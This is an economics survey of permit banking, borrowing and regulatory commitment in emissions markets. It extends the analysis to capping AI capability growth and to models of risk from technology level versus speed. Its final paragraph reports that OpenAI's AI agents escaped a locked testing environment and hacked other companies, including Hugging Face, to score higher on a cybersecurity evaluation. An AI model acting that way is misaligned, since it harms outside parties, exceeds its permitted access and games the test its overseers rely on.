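In Weitzman's model, the regulator announces a number of permits and keeps to it for the whole cycle. In practice, governments revise their caps, and firms know this, so a firm deciding whether to save a permit has to guess how future rules will affect its value. The firm also has to consider that its costs may jump when it can't borrow permits.

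### Saving permits as a precaution

If firms can bank permits but not borrow them, they can spread a surplus over later periods but not a shortage. This gives them a reason to save permits even when they expect costs and caps to stay the same.

Suppose the government issues 50 permits in each of three periods and nobody discounts the future. Marginal abatement cost is 100 minus emissions, except that in the second period a shock is equally likely to raise or lower it by 20. Firms learn the direction of the shock only when that period begins.

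If firms save no permits in the first period, a high-cost shock raises the second-period price to 70. After a low-cost shock, they save 10 permits for the third period, which keeps the second-period price at 40 instead of 30. The average of 70 and 40 is 55, but the first-period price is 50. Firms therefore save permits in the first period until its price equals the expected second-period price. This happens when they save about 2.9 permits, at a price of 52.9.

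A permit saved at 52.9 will be worth 38.6 if costs turn out low and 67.1 if they turn out high. Firms save it in case costs turn out high, so it's worth more than it would be if costs were certain to match the forecast. If firms could borrow from the third period, the second-period price would be 40 or 60, averaging 50, and firms would save nothing.

Merchants store grain for much the same reason. Their buying after a good harvest limits the fall in price, but once the stored grain runs out, nobody can eat next year's crop. Hasegawa and Salant credit Schennach with first noticing the link between permit banking and research on stored commodities.

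Firms save fewer permits as a precaution when they are more impatient. If they discount at 10%, they save none in the example when shocks are plus or minus 20, but about 2.3 when shocks are plus or minus 40.

### Doubts about the cap

Uncertainty about the cap can have the same effect as uncertainty about costs. If costs are certain but the government might issue either 30 or 70 permits in the second period, firms again save 2.9 permits in the first.

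When firms think a future cap might change in only one direction, the bank can grow or shrink depending on that direction. In the two-period example with a 10% discount rate, firms that are sure of 50 permits in each period want to borrow 2.4 permits. If they think the second-period cap is equally likely to be 50 or 30, they bank 2.4. If they think it's equally likely to be 50 or 70, they want to borrow 7.1, because they expect permits to be cheap when they have to repay.

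Firms may also bank fewer permits because they fear the government will cancel them. When the government issues 70 permits and then 30, firms bank 17.6 if they see no risk of cancellation and 15 if they see a 10% chance. If they see a 50% chance, they bank only 1.3, even though permits will become scarcer.

### When firms expect the government to give way

Borrowing can make a looser cap more likely. Suppose every unit in the two-period example does 50 of harm, so the best price is always 50. Firms borrow 2.4 permits, and if the government keeps to its cap, the second-period price will be 52.4. By then the first period's emissions have already happened, and the government would do better to issue another 2.4 permits and bring the price back to 50.

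Firms that foresee this will borrow more. They know that the second-period price will be 50 whatever they do, so they emit until the first-period price is 50/1.1, or 45.5. They borrow 4.5 permits, the government forgives the debt, and total emissions are 104.5 instead of 100. A credible promise not to forgive the debt would have prevented this, but once the debt exists, the government no longer wants to keep the promise. Economists call such a promise time inconsistent.

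The problem can arise even without banking or borrowing. Biglaiser, Horowitz and Quiggin (1995), in *Dynamic Pollution Regulation*, showed that a perfectly competitive permit market may miss the social optimum because the best permit policy is usually time inconsistent. It is inconsistent because firms invest in cleaner equipment, and the best number of permits depends on how much of it they have. This happens even though the regulator in their model has complete information, including about firms' costs.

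Suppose new equipment lowers marginal abatement cost from 100 minus emissions to 80 minus emissions, and each unit of emissions still does 50 of harm. The best level of emissions falls from 50 to 30, so a government that promised 50 permits will want to take 20 back. A firm that expects to lose free permits if it invests has a reason to invest less. A tax of 50 per unit would be right both before and after the change. Biglaiser and colleagues found that pollution taxes in their model reach the optimum and leave the government with no reason to change them.

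### How long banking can imitate a fixed price

*Prices versus quantities versus bankable quantities* (Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer, 2012) simulates how far banking would give firms the benefit of a fixed price if the government could commit to its caps for decades. The simulation covers American greenhouse gases and uses numbers based on the Waxman–Markey bill.

Firms in the model start with emissions of 6 billion tons a year, which would grow by 0.35% a year without regulation. The government issues 6 billion permits in the first year and 3.4% fewer each year after that. Firms discount at 5%, can bank without limit and can borrow up to one year's permits. Marginal abatement cost shifts by random amounts, typically about $4 a ton at first, and 80% of each shock carries over to the next year. Firms know the current shock but not later ones.

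Fell and colleagues worked backward from the last year to find the cheapest choice for every combination of bank and shock, then simulated 10,000 random histories. They compared the results with a price policy and with fixed yearly quantities, both set to give the same expected emissions as banking. The comparison therefore leaves out what firms save by smoothing their emissions under a cap they know will tighten.

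| Years covered | Gain from a price policy over fixed quantities ($ billion) | Gain from banking over fixed quantities ($ billion) | Banking's share of the price policy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 98% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 98% |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | 96% |
| 20 | 21 | 17 | 83% |
| 40 | 29 | 17 | 58% |

Banking does nearly as well as a fixed price for ten years and fairly well for twenty, and after that it adds almost nothing. The reason is how long firms expect the bank to last. If shocks are independent, nobody discounts and the slope of marginal cost is constant, a shock that would raise the price by $4 under a fixed cap raises it by only

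4 / (1 + s)

where *s* is the number of further years before firms reach the borrowing limit. Firms spread the extra cost over all those years.

Persistent shocks are harder to spread over time. With the simulation's discount rate and persistence, a $4 shock moves the price by about 55 cents if the limit is twenty years away, about $2.17 if it's five years away, and nearly the full $4 at the limit. The simulated firms face a noticeable risk of reaching the limit from about 2030, but prices become more volatile well before then.

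The result depends heavily on a falling cap. When Fell and colleagues spread the same total evenly, at 2.84 billion permits a year, banking achieved only 12% of the price policy's gain over twenty years. The price started at about $36 and rose by less than 1% a year, so firms wanted to borrow rather than save. They would have banked only if costs had fallen unusually far, enough to cut the price by more than 20%. With the original falling cap, letting firms borrow up to four years' permits raised banking's share of the gain from 83% to 93%, and making shocks independent raised it to 97%.

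The bank that firms build up to prepare for a stricter cap also protects them against surprises, while a level cap gives them little such protection. Fell and colleagues assumed that marginal harm is almost flat, which is why they treat results close to those of a fixed price as a success. They also left out policy changes, though they observe that climate policies often stay fixed for a decade or two at most. If so, the government would probably revise the cap schedule that firms in their model plan around before the bank ran out.

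### Setting today's price through tomorrow's supply

If governments are going to revise caps anyway, they might use the revisions to steady the price. Newell, Pizer and Zhang worked out how in *Managing Permit Markets to Stabilize Prices* (2003; journal version 2005). They start from the price rule for permits that earn interest but replace the known future price with the expected one, so today's price depends on the supply that firms expect tomorrow. This rule fixes only the ratio of the two prices. With 10% permit interest and a 10% discount rate, prices of 50 today and 50 tomorrow satisfy it, and so do 20 and 20. Even a price of zero forever satisfies it if firms can borrow without limit, since they could cut no emissions and cover each year's permit debt with a larger one. The regulator therefore needs a second rule to set the price level.

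Newell and colleagues suggest anchoring the permit price in a final period, after which firms can neither bank nor borrow. The regulator issues enough permits to make the expected price in that period equal the target. Suppose the target price is 50, borrowed permits carry 10% interest, and a shock raises first-period costs by 10. Firms emit 60, borrow 10 permits and owe 11. If the shock isn't expected to last, the regulator issues 61 permits in the second period, which leaves 50 after firms repay. Because firms expect this, the first-period price stays at 50. Only a new shock in the second period can push the price off target, and regulators can limit that error by keeping the final period short.

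For a program with no end date, they propose adjusting supply after every period. The regulator can't see the shock but can work it out from the price and the amount of abatement. It then gives firms back only the permits that the shock would have justified at the target price. Suppose that after the same shock firms let the price slip to 40 and emit 70. They owe 22 permits, but the regulator issues only 11 extra, leaving them with a growing debt. A limit on borrowing eventually forces them to repay it, and firms that foresee this have a reason to cut emissions more now.

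Both schemes rely on promises that the regulator will later want to break. In the final period, the regulator would do better to let firms keep banking and borrowing, which would steady that period's price too. In the endless program, it would do better to forgive firms that have reached the borrowing limit than to let the price overshoot. Newell and colleagues reply that governments keep such promises all the time, citing time limits on welfare payments and "three strikes" sentencing. This isn't very reassuring, since welfare recipients and prisoners have far less influence over legislators than electricity companies do.

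They concede that tools that take effect immediately might work better. A regulator could buy and sell permits at the target price, much as the US central bank trades government securities to influence interest rates. It could also require firms to hold a reserve of unused permits and adjust that reserve when costs change.

### Letting a revised cap act before it arrives

Newell and colleagues take the right price as given, but regulators also learn about harm. In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, Pizer and Prest (2019) found that banking can make that learning take effect earlier.

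Suppose firms learn in the first period that each unit of emissions does 60 of harm instead of 50, and they expect the regulator to adjust the second period's permit supply in response. They therefore expect a second-period price of 60. With 10% permit interest, they save permits until the first-period price is also 60, which means emitting 40 and banking 10. The bank grows to 11, the regulator issues 29 more permits, and firms again emit 40. Emissions are at the right level in both periods, although the regulator acted only in the second. A tax of 50, set before the news, would have been too low throughout the first period.

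According to Pizer and Prest, the choice between a tax and tradable permits in this setting depends on what firms expect the government to do, rather than on the slope condition. If the government maximizes welfare and firms predict its changes correctly, permits can reach the best possible outcome and a tax can't. The advantage shifts back toward a tax when governments set policy badly or firms guess wrong. If firms in the example expect lobbying to hold the second-period price at 40, they will emit 60 in the first period. The outdated tax would have kept emissions to 50, closer to the ideal 40.

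The same link between periods explains why banking had an extra advantage in Heutel's earlier model when the regulator could adjust the second period's permits. Without banking, that adjustment comes too late to affect the first period. The published version, *Bankability and Information in Pollution Policy* (Heutel 2020), concludes that cost smoothing can make banking more efficient, but doesn't always.

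Tarui seems to reach the opposite conclusion for stock harm. In his model, the regulator knows firms' costs but not how fast the stock will decay. It sets a fixed total at the start if firms can bank, and waits for news about the stock if they can't. Tarui proved that under these assumptions a market with banking and borrowing does no better than one without, and can do worse, but only because the total is fixed. His remedy is to allow banking and borrowing while updating the number of permits. Firms then have to treat a permit as a risky asset, since they know neither its future price nor how many more the regulator will issue.

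### Cancelling out the bank

Lintunen and Kuusela (2015), in *Optimal Management of Markets for Bankable Emission Permits*, studied a market where firms can bank permits but not borrow them, and where the regulator sets each period's cap before it knows the state of the economy. They found that the regulator should cancel out the bank's effect on future prices by issuing one fewer permit for each permit that firms carry over.

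Banking then puts a floor under the price. Suppose the regulator always aims for an expected price of 50 next period, and firms discount at 10%. Firms buy and save permits whenever the price would otherwise fall below 45.5 (50/1.1). A temporary shock that lowers costs by 10 would cut the price to 40 without banking. Firms instead save 5.5 permits, which keeps the price at 45.5, and the regulator issues 5.5 fewer permits next period. Total emissions fall because abatement was cheap. A shock that raises costs by 10 still pushes the price to 60, since firms can't borrow permits.

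Lintunen and Kuusela find that when shocks last, the cap should move with the business cycle, so regulators should tighten it in a downturn. Firms would emit less in a recession even without a cap, so they would have to cut very little to meet a fixed one.

The policy still faces the commitment problem, because firms decide how many permits to save by guessing the next cap. Lintunen and Kuusela (2018), in *Business cycles and emission trading with banking*, therefore looked for a policy that the regulator would want to follow in every period given current conditions, without being bound by earlier promises. Their policy combines features of a tax and a cap, and banking remains essential even though the regulator can choose a new cap every period. In the European carbon market from 2009 to 2013, it would have produced a steadier price and stricter limits than firms actually faced.

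### Reading costs from the bank

For stock harm, Gerlagh and Heijmans go further by using the bank as a source of information. If firms save more permits than expected, the regulator can infer that abatement has turned out cheap and that the total cap is too loose. Ordinary banking leaves the cap unchanged in this case. Under their "Responsive Quotas", firms can bank and borrow one for one, but the regulator adjusts the number of new permits based on how many permits firms have saved.

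Their model has no discounting. Suppose marginal harm is 50 when total emissions are 100 and rises by 0.5 with each further unit. A shock lowers first-period costs by 10, and firms expect ordinary costs in the second period. With ordinary banking, firms emit 45 in the first period and 55 in the second at a price of 45, although marginal harm is 50. The table compares this with the best responsive rule.

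| | First-period emissions | Second-period emissions | Total | Price | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary banking | 45 | 55 | 100 | 45 | 50 |
| Responsive rule | 42.5 | 52.5 | 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 |

Firms save 7.5 permits under the responsive rule, and the regulator issues 45 new ones in the second period instead of 50. In general, if *c* is the slope of marginal abatement cost, *b* the slope of marginal harm and α the share of a cost shock that firms expect to persist, then each permit saved should reduce the total by

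(1 + α) × c / [(1 − α) × b + c]

In the example, this is two thirds of a permit. It rises to two permits if shocks persist completely, because abatement will be just as cheap in the second period. If marginal harm is extremely steep, it is close to zero, and ordinary banking is best.

The rule does not adjust banked permits, and Gerlagh and Heijmans argue that paying interest on them would distort firms' choices when harm comes purely from a stock. This follows from their assumptions, which match the earlier case where harm depends only on the final total and the stock does not decay. If the stock does harm every year and firms discount, interest on banked permits still serves a purpose.

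With more periods, the regulator can respond more often. Gerlagh and Heijmans prove that, once there are many periods, doubling their number cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter. Doubling cuts it to about a sixteenth if the regulator sells permits in the last period at a fixed price based on past emissions. Under ordinary banking, some loss remains however many periods there are.

The European carbon market has had a cruder rule of this kind since its 2018 reform. In the version Gerlagh and Heijmans describe, the regulator withholds some new permits when the bank exceeds 833 million and later cancels some of those permits. The European rule can only tighten the cap, while Gerlagh and Heijmans's own rule would adjust smoothly and could also loosen it.

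### When the bank gives the wrong signal

Firms may also save permits because they expect abatement to become more expensive. *Revealing Future Abatement Costs from Permit Banking Behavior* (2019) treats the bank as evidence of this expectation. If firms are saving for this reason, a regulator who interprets the bank as evidence of low costs today will move the cap in the wrong direction.

Suppose that in the last example first-period costs are normal, but firms learn early that second-period costs will be 20 higher. The best response is to raise total emissions from 100 to 110, with a price of 55 in both periods. Under the responsive rule, firms save 15 permits, the regulator mistakes this for a sign of low abatement costs, and the total falls to 90. The price is then 65, although one more unit of emissions would cause only 45 of harm. Ordinary banking would have kept the total at 100.

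Gerlagh and Heijmans acknowledge this weakness and note that a rule based on prices avoids it. With ordinary banking, firms save permits on news that abatement is cheap today or will be expensive tomorrow, but the first lowers the price to 45 and the second raises it to 60. So a regulator who watches the price as well as the bank can tell which news caused the saving.

The weakness also undermines one of the rule's main attractions, which is that, according to Gerlagh and Heijmans, the regulator would never want to depart from it. That is true as long as the bank reflects costs correctly, because the price then matches expected marginal harm. When firms are saving permits for years when they expect higher costs, the price can be far from marginal harm, and the regulator has good reason to abandon the rule.

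Precautionary saving can also mislead the regulator. In the three-period example, firms save 2.9 permits without any news about costs. Suppose the regulator offsets the bank once, by issuing one fewer permit in the second period for each permit saved. Each firm still gains by saving, but together they can no longer add to the second period's supply, so their saving no longer protects them against a high-cost shock. They save 5 permits instead of 2.9, and the shock still drives the price to 70.

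Even when the bank reveals current costs, the regulator needs to know how long shocks last and how steep both curves are. In the example, the right supply adjustment for one saved permit ranges from two thirds of a permit to two permits, depending on whether shocks vanish or persist. Gerlagh and Heijmans concede that their model, like most others, assumes the regulator knows these things.

Newer models are more realistic but don't remove this difficulty. Dubois, Sahuc and Vermandel (2025), in *A General Equilibrium Approach to Carbon Permit Banking*, model an entire economy on its way to climate neutrality by 2050, with banking but no borrowing. Firms use the bank to smooth their demand for permits over the business cycle, and the effects of recent European rules depend critically on the bank. Bonesini and Lanaro (2026), in *Mean-Field Model for Pollution Abatement via Cap and Trade Mechanism*,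 let the regulator adjust supply continuously through auctions, weighing emissions against output. But to stop permits from piling up, they make firms pay a penalty on any left over at the end, so their model is a poor guide to a large bank that firms hold because they don't trust the future cap.

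## What banking and borrowing do when AI capability growth is capped

As with pollutants, a government could try to cap the growth of AI capability by issuing permits, each letting a developer raise capability by one unit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses six rules for pacing AI, including pauses and minimum shares of computing power for safety research. None of them uses tradable permits, so permit theory offers only an analogy here.

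In the analogy, capability is the stock and its growth is the flow. The decay rate γ is close to zero because knowledge persists. A company can delete a model, but its engineers still know how to build another. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, go further and assume that the level of a technology never falls.

The rules for stock harm would apply directly if capability behaved like a long-lived pollutant in every other way. But some advances in technology make people safer, as vaccines do, while more of a pollutant is rarely an improvement. It's also possible that the danger comes from how fast capability grows rather than from the level it reaches.

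### Risk from the level and risk from the climb

State risk depends on the level of technology already reached. If many people know how to engineer a dangerous virus, the danger lasts as long as they know it. Transition risk comes from advancing the technology, such as by running a new experiment or switching on an AI system whose effects nobody can predict.

Models of both kinds use a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, which adds up over time to a total hazard. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total hazard of 0.12. The chance of surviving a total hazard of *X* is e^(−X), so the chance of catastrophe within the year is about 11%.

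Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a formula that can represent either kind of risk. Without any policy response, it is

hazard rate = k × A^α × v^ζ

where *A* is the level of technology, *v* is the speed at which it rises and *k* is a constant. The exponent α determines whether higher levels are more dangerous (above zero) or less (below zero). The exponent ζ determines how much speed matters. If ζ is zero, speed has no direct effect and all the risk is state risk. If ζ is above zero, the hazard vanishes when growth stops.

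### When faster growth lowers total risk

Suppose technology rises by one small unit, so that *A* hardly changes on the way. At speed *v* this takes 1/v years. The total risk is the hazard rate multiplied by the time it lasts:

total risk = k × A^α × v^ζ × (1/v) = k × A^α × v^(ζ − 1)

Higher speed therefore raises the hazard in each year of the climb, unless ζ is zero, but it also shortens the climb. The table shows what happens when speed doubles.

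| ζ | Hazard rate during the climb | Time taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved | Halved |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | Halved | 0.71 times as high |
| 1 | Doubled | Halved | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Halved | Doubled |

Faster growth lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. This holds for any range of levels, because a large increase is a series of small ones. The exponent α affects how much risk each level carries, but not whether faster growth lowers the total.

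Introducing two new technologies together is more dangerous than introducing them one after the other when ζ is above 1, and safer when ζ is below 1.

The economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model is the case in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it matches their formula with α = −1 and ζ = 1, so the hazard rate is *k* times technology's percentage growth rate. Each doubling of technology then carries the same risk, however long it takes. If *k* is 0.01, one doubling carries a risk of about 0.7%, and ten carry a combined risk of about 6.7%.

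A society in this position can reduce the total risk only by stopping. Jones (2024) therefore asks, in *The AI Dilemma*, under what conditions people should stop rapid AI progress rather than continue it.

Gan's model adds state risk to transition risk of this neutral kind. Slower growth then leaves the transition risk unchanged but adds months of state risk. In his main scenario, a limit on research lengthens the climb from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing in the extra year, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

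Once ζ is above 1, slowing down can help, but only up to a point. Suppose state risk is 1 per period and transition risk is 4 times the square of the speed. The total risk per unit of progress is then

1/v + 4v

which is 5 at a speed of 1, 4 at a speed of 0.5 and 10.4 at a speed of 0.1. The safest speed is 0.5. If growth is faster than that, slowing it reduces risk, but bringing it almost to a halt is worse than doing nothing.

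Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make this best speed the main result of a December 2025 version. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they explain that the best rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The newsletter presents this as a strong case against slowing down, but that doesn't follow, because a best speed of 0.5 is positive but only half the current speed in the example.

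### How a policy response changes the result

The analysis so far assumes that nobody reacts to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's full formula multiplies the hazard rate by *x*^β, where *x* is the share of possible consumption that society keeps after giving up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. The exponent β measures how strongly these sacrifices reduce the hazard.

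A planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up little consumption at first. As society gets richer, extra consumption is worth less and survival is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share. Risk can therefore rise and later fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution.

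In the paper's illustration of state risk, the yearly hazard is about 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump forward in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because society skips ten years of danger.

A policy response can also make speed safer when growth itself is risky. Let η measure how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner write γ, which here means the decay rate.) If η is above 1 and society is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

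ζ < 1 + β/(η − 1)

With β at 2 and η at 1.5, the values in their illustration, the threshold rises from 1 to 5.

Suppose ζ is 2 and speed doubles, so the climb takes half as long. If the planner doesn't respond, the hazard rate quadruples and total risk doubles. If the planner does respond, it cuts *x* to 57% of what it would have been. The hazard rate then rises to only 1.32 times its old level, and total risk falls by about a third.

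But this means the planner responds to the faster growth by cutting everyone's consumption by 43% for as long as that growth lasts. It's hard to imagine a government doing that, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner qualify the result. They assume that the same sacrifice protects against every risky project at once, which is reasonable for testing wastewater for new viruses, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs separately. They also assume that policy is optimal. Before society starts making sacrifices, the threshold is still 1.

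They give an example of their own in which faster growth is disastrous. The hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where *t* is the number of years from now, so safety improves with time however fast technology grows. If technology follows the square root of 1 + t, total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it follows (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and survival is impossible. The effect of speed therefore depends heavily on whether safety improves with technology or with time.

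### Steady use, banking and borrowing

Suppose capability starts at 1 and the government issues permits for one unit of growth in each of two periods. Any growth happens at the start of a period. Developers can use the permits steadily (1, 1), bank the first one (0, 2) or borrow the second (2, 0). With steady use, capability is 2 in the first period and 3 in the second. With banking it is 1 and then 3, and with borrowing it is 3 in both.

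The table gives total harm for four kinds of harm, without discounting.

| Harm in each period | α | ζ | Steady (1, 1) | Banking (0, 2) | Borrowing (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Growth squared | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Growth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 divided by the level | −1 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Each choice in the table is safest under some assumption about harm. If a higher level of capability is more dangerous, waiting is safest. If sudden growth is dangerous, a steady pace is safest. If harm is proportional to growth, as in Jones's model, timing makes no difference. If risk falls as the level rises, borrowing is safest because developers reach the safer level sooner.

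In the top row ζ is zero, so by the earlier result faster growth should lower total risk, yet borrowing does the most harm there. This is because borrowing differs from an acceleration in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's sense, which gets developers through the dangerous levels sooner and lets them carry on. Developers who borrow a permit reach level 3 early but then have to wait there, because they have used up their permits.

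Suppose the harm in each period equals the capability level until the level reaches 4, when the danger ends for good. With steady growth of one unit per period, the level is 2, then 3, then 4, and total harm is 5. If the government issues an extra permit in the first period, the level is 3, then 4, and total harm is 3. If developers instead borrow that permit from the second period, the level is 3, then 3, then 4, and total harm is 6.

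Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a change like borrowing a temporary level effect, in which technology rises above its old path for a while and then rejoins it. In the two-period example, borrowing puts the level at 3 instead of 2 for one period, so total harm changes by the difference in harm between those two levels. In slides for a January 2025 talk, they describe the effect on total risk as "ambiguous". Their general argument for faster growth therefore doesn't settle whether a permit scheme should allow borrowing.

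### Permit interest and limits on banking

A government that wants to keep total harm at the steady-use level could let developers bank or borrow permits on terms that cancel any harm this adds. The terms depend on the row of the table.

If harm equals the level, a unit of growth in the first period does harm in both periods, while a unit in the second does harm only once. A developer should therefore repay two permits for each one it borrows, which is a permit interest rate of 100%. If it borrows half a permit and repays a whole one, growth is 1.5 in the first period and zero in the second. The level is then 2.5 in both periods, and total harm is still 5.

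As in Tarui's model, the rate is this high only because the example ignores harm after the second period. If capability does harm for 20 periods, the rate is about 5% (developers repay 20/19 permits for each one they borrow). If the harm never ends, the rate equals the discount rate, as for a lasting pollutant. Banking needs no limit in this case because every period of delay reduces harm, and a simple ban on borrowing would stop developers from increasing it.

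If harm equals growth squared, moving permits between periods in either direction increases total harm. A developer that borrows 0.2 permits should repay 0.25, and one that borrows 0.4 should repay 0.8. A developer that banks its whole first permit should get back only 0.41, because growth of 1.41 in one period does as much harm as growth of 1 in each of two. No single interest rate can set all these terms, since a positive rate makes borrowers repay more than they borrowed but also gives savers more than they banked.

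Charging interest at the developers' own discount rate, as Kling and Rubin proposed for pollution, would remove the incentive to borrow out of impatience. It wouldn't prevent a burst of growth when developers have another reason to wait, such as a new generation of chips due next year. To stop such a burst, the government needs to limit how many permits developers can use in one period. The limit doesn't have to be very strict. If they can use no more than 1.2 permits per period, the worst they can do is use 0.8 in one period and 1.2 in the other, which raises total harm only from 2 to 2.08.

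If harm equals growth, the best rule for banking and borrowing depends on whether the government discounts future harm. A government that cares only about the total chance of catastrophe should allow unlimited banking and borrowing at a one-for-one rate. A government that discounts future harm should charge interest at the discount rate, because it considers a catastrophe next year less bad than one this year. That view has some basis, since people would at least have the extra year.

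If harm is 1 divided by the capability level, each unit of growth makes people safer. The cap itself therefore does harm, so no permit interest rate is right, and the government should encourage growth rather than ration it. If the cap has to stay for some other reason, developers should be free to borrow, and the government should discourage banking.

### When more than one kind of harm matters

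Harm can also depend on both the level and its growth. If harm is the level plus growth squared, the totals are 7 for steady use, 8 for banking and 10 for borrowing. Banking would be best if growth squared had less than half this weight. Borrowing is worst whatever the weight, because it reaches the higher level sooner and also concentrates the growth.

Harm per period may also peak at an intermediate capability level, as on the Kuznets curve. Suppose harm is 1 per period at level 1, 5 at level 2 and 1 again at level 3. Steady use leaves the level at 2 for a whole period, and total harm is 6. Banking and borrowing both skip that level, and total harm is 2. A rule that forces developers to use one permit per period would then raise total harm from 2 to 6. But a government would have to know where the peak is to take advantage of this.

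A policy response can reverse the growth-squared result. The planner described earlier cuts consumption when growth speeds up, so doubling the speed of growth raises the hazard rate by only 32%. If the hazard rate doesn't depend on the level of capability, banking and borrowing each cause 1.32 units of harm, compared with 2 for steady use. A limit on bursts of growth is therefore most useful where nobody expects safety policy to respond that strongly.

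If safety improves with calendar time instead, banking and borrowing change total harm even in the neutral case. Suppose each unit of growth does 1 unit of harm in the first period but only 0.5 in the second, because safety researchers have had time to work. Using one permit in each period then does 1.5 units of harm, banking the first permit so that both are used in the second period does 1, and borrowing the second so that both are used in the first does 2. Developers that borrow one permit should therefore repay two, so that borrowing doesn't increase total harm.

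Gan's model has something like banking even without permits. A lab pauses for a year at the start of the climb while its computing power keeps doubling every six months. When it resumes, it moves through the later levels faster, so it finishes only about five months late. Even if safety research achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%, because the lab waits at a low level, where the hazard is small, and spends less time at the dangerous levels near the top. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability because the lab waits at a more dangerous level.

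These figures are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements. The result also depends on transition risk being proportional to speed. Gan points out that if risk rises more than proportionally, the fast catch-up after a pause could add risk. A permit scheme could prevent the catch-up by limiting banking, but the lab would then spend longer at the dangerous levels.

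### A ceiling on the level

Banking and borrowing change the path capability takes from 1 to 3, but a ceiling determines whether it can go higher. If the government sets a ceiling of 3 and no other rule, all three paths in the example comply, and impatient developers will probably go straight to 3.

A cap on growth, by contrast, never stops capability from rising. With one new permit each period, capability reaches 11 after ten periods. The table compares the total harm over those ten periods with the harm under a ceiling of 3 that developers reach immediately.

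| Harm in each period | One unit of growth per period | Ceiling of 3, reached at once |
|---|---|---|
| The level | 65 | 30 |
| Growth squared | 10 | 4 |
| Growth | 10 | 2 |
| 1 divided by the level | 2.02 | 3.33 |

The ceiling does less harm in every row except the last, even though it allows a sudden jump at the start. In Jones's neutral case, it reduces total risk, which no rule about timing can do. The comparison leaves out the benefits of higher capability, which could be large.

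A ceiling on capability is also stricter than a ceiling on a pollutant. When a pollutant is at its ceiling, the government can still issue permits for as much as decays each year. Capability hardly decays, so the government could issue no more permits once the ceiling was reached.

Any state risk at the capability cap lasts as long as the cap does. A hazard of 0.1% a year gives a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain when the hazard depends only on the capability level. If all the risk instead comes from increasing capability, stopping is the safest choice.

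A ceiling on capability fits best if harm begins only above some known level. This is the fixed-budget problem again, so the government could issue a fixed total of permits and allow one-for-one banking and borrowing.

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo found that a fixed tax on research and development up to a hard quota gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how a firm will learn about the technology's dangers.

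A limit on the level can also rise over time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo study a limit that applies at each date and that the regulator can revise as it learns more. In the two-period example, limits of 2 and then 3 allow steady use and banking but not borrowing, because a developer that stays below the limit can catch up later but can't exceed the limit at any date.

They prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case result across all the ways a firm might learn and a range of preferences it might have. The firms in their model care less than society does about the harm, or gain more from success. Such a firm slows down voluntarily only when waiting for more information is valuable enough that society would want it to wait too, so the regulator can let it save its unused room under the limit. With a finite number of technology levels, this is also the only rule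 with the same worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. A government that promises not to forgive borrowed permits has no guarantee that it won't later want to break that promise.

Gan caps the monthly hazard instead, so capability can rise as safety knowledge accumulates. In his main scenario, the final model's hazard without any protection is about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes at least 17 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. If that research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet the ceiling without delaying progress by more than a year.

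In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, only the level of technology matters, not how fast it got there. Their rising limit would let a developer wait for years and then jump to the current maximum in one step. If harm is proportional to the square of growth in each period, this jump corresponds to the (0, 2) path, which does twice as much harm as steady use. The government would then need to limit growth in each period as well as the level.

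## Whether the danger of AI progress lies in its speed or in the level reached

People who want to restrain AI rarely write down a formula for its harm, but their proposals imply one. A waiting period between models makes sense if the danger comes from moving too fast, while a ceiling makes sense if any system above a certain level is dangerous, however slowly developers get there.

### The case for limiting speed

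In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They fear that once AI automates AI research, capability could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want the option to "buy time" for security and oversight, which competition prevents any company or country from doing alone. They don't name a capability level at which development should stop.

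Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same month that developers may have to slow down so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had just revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman's remark implies that a capability can be dangerous when it arrives and much safer a few years later.

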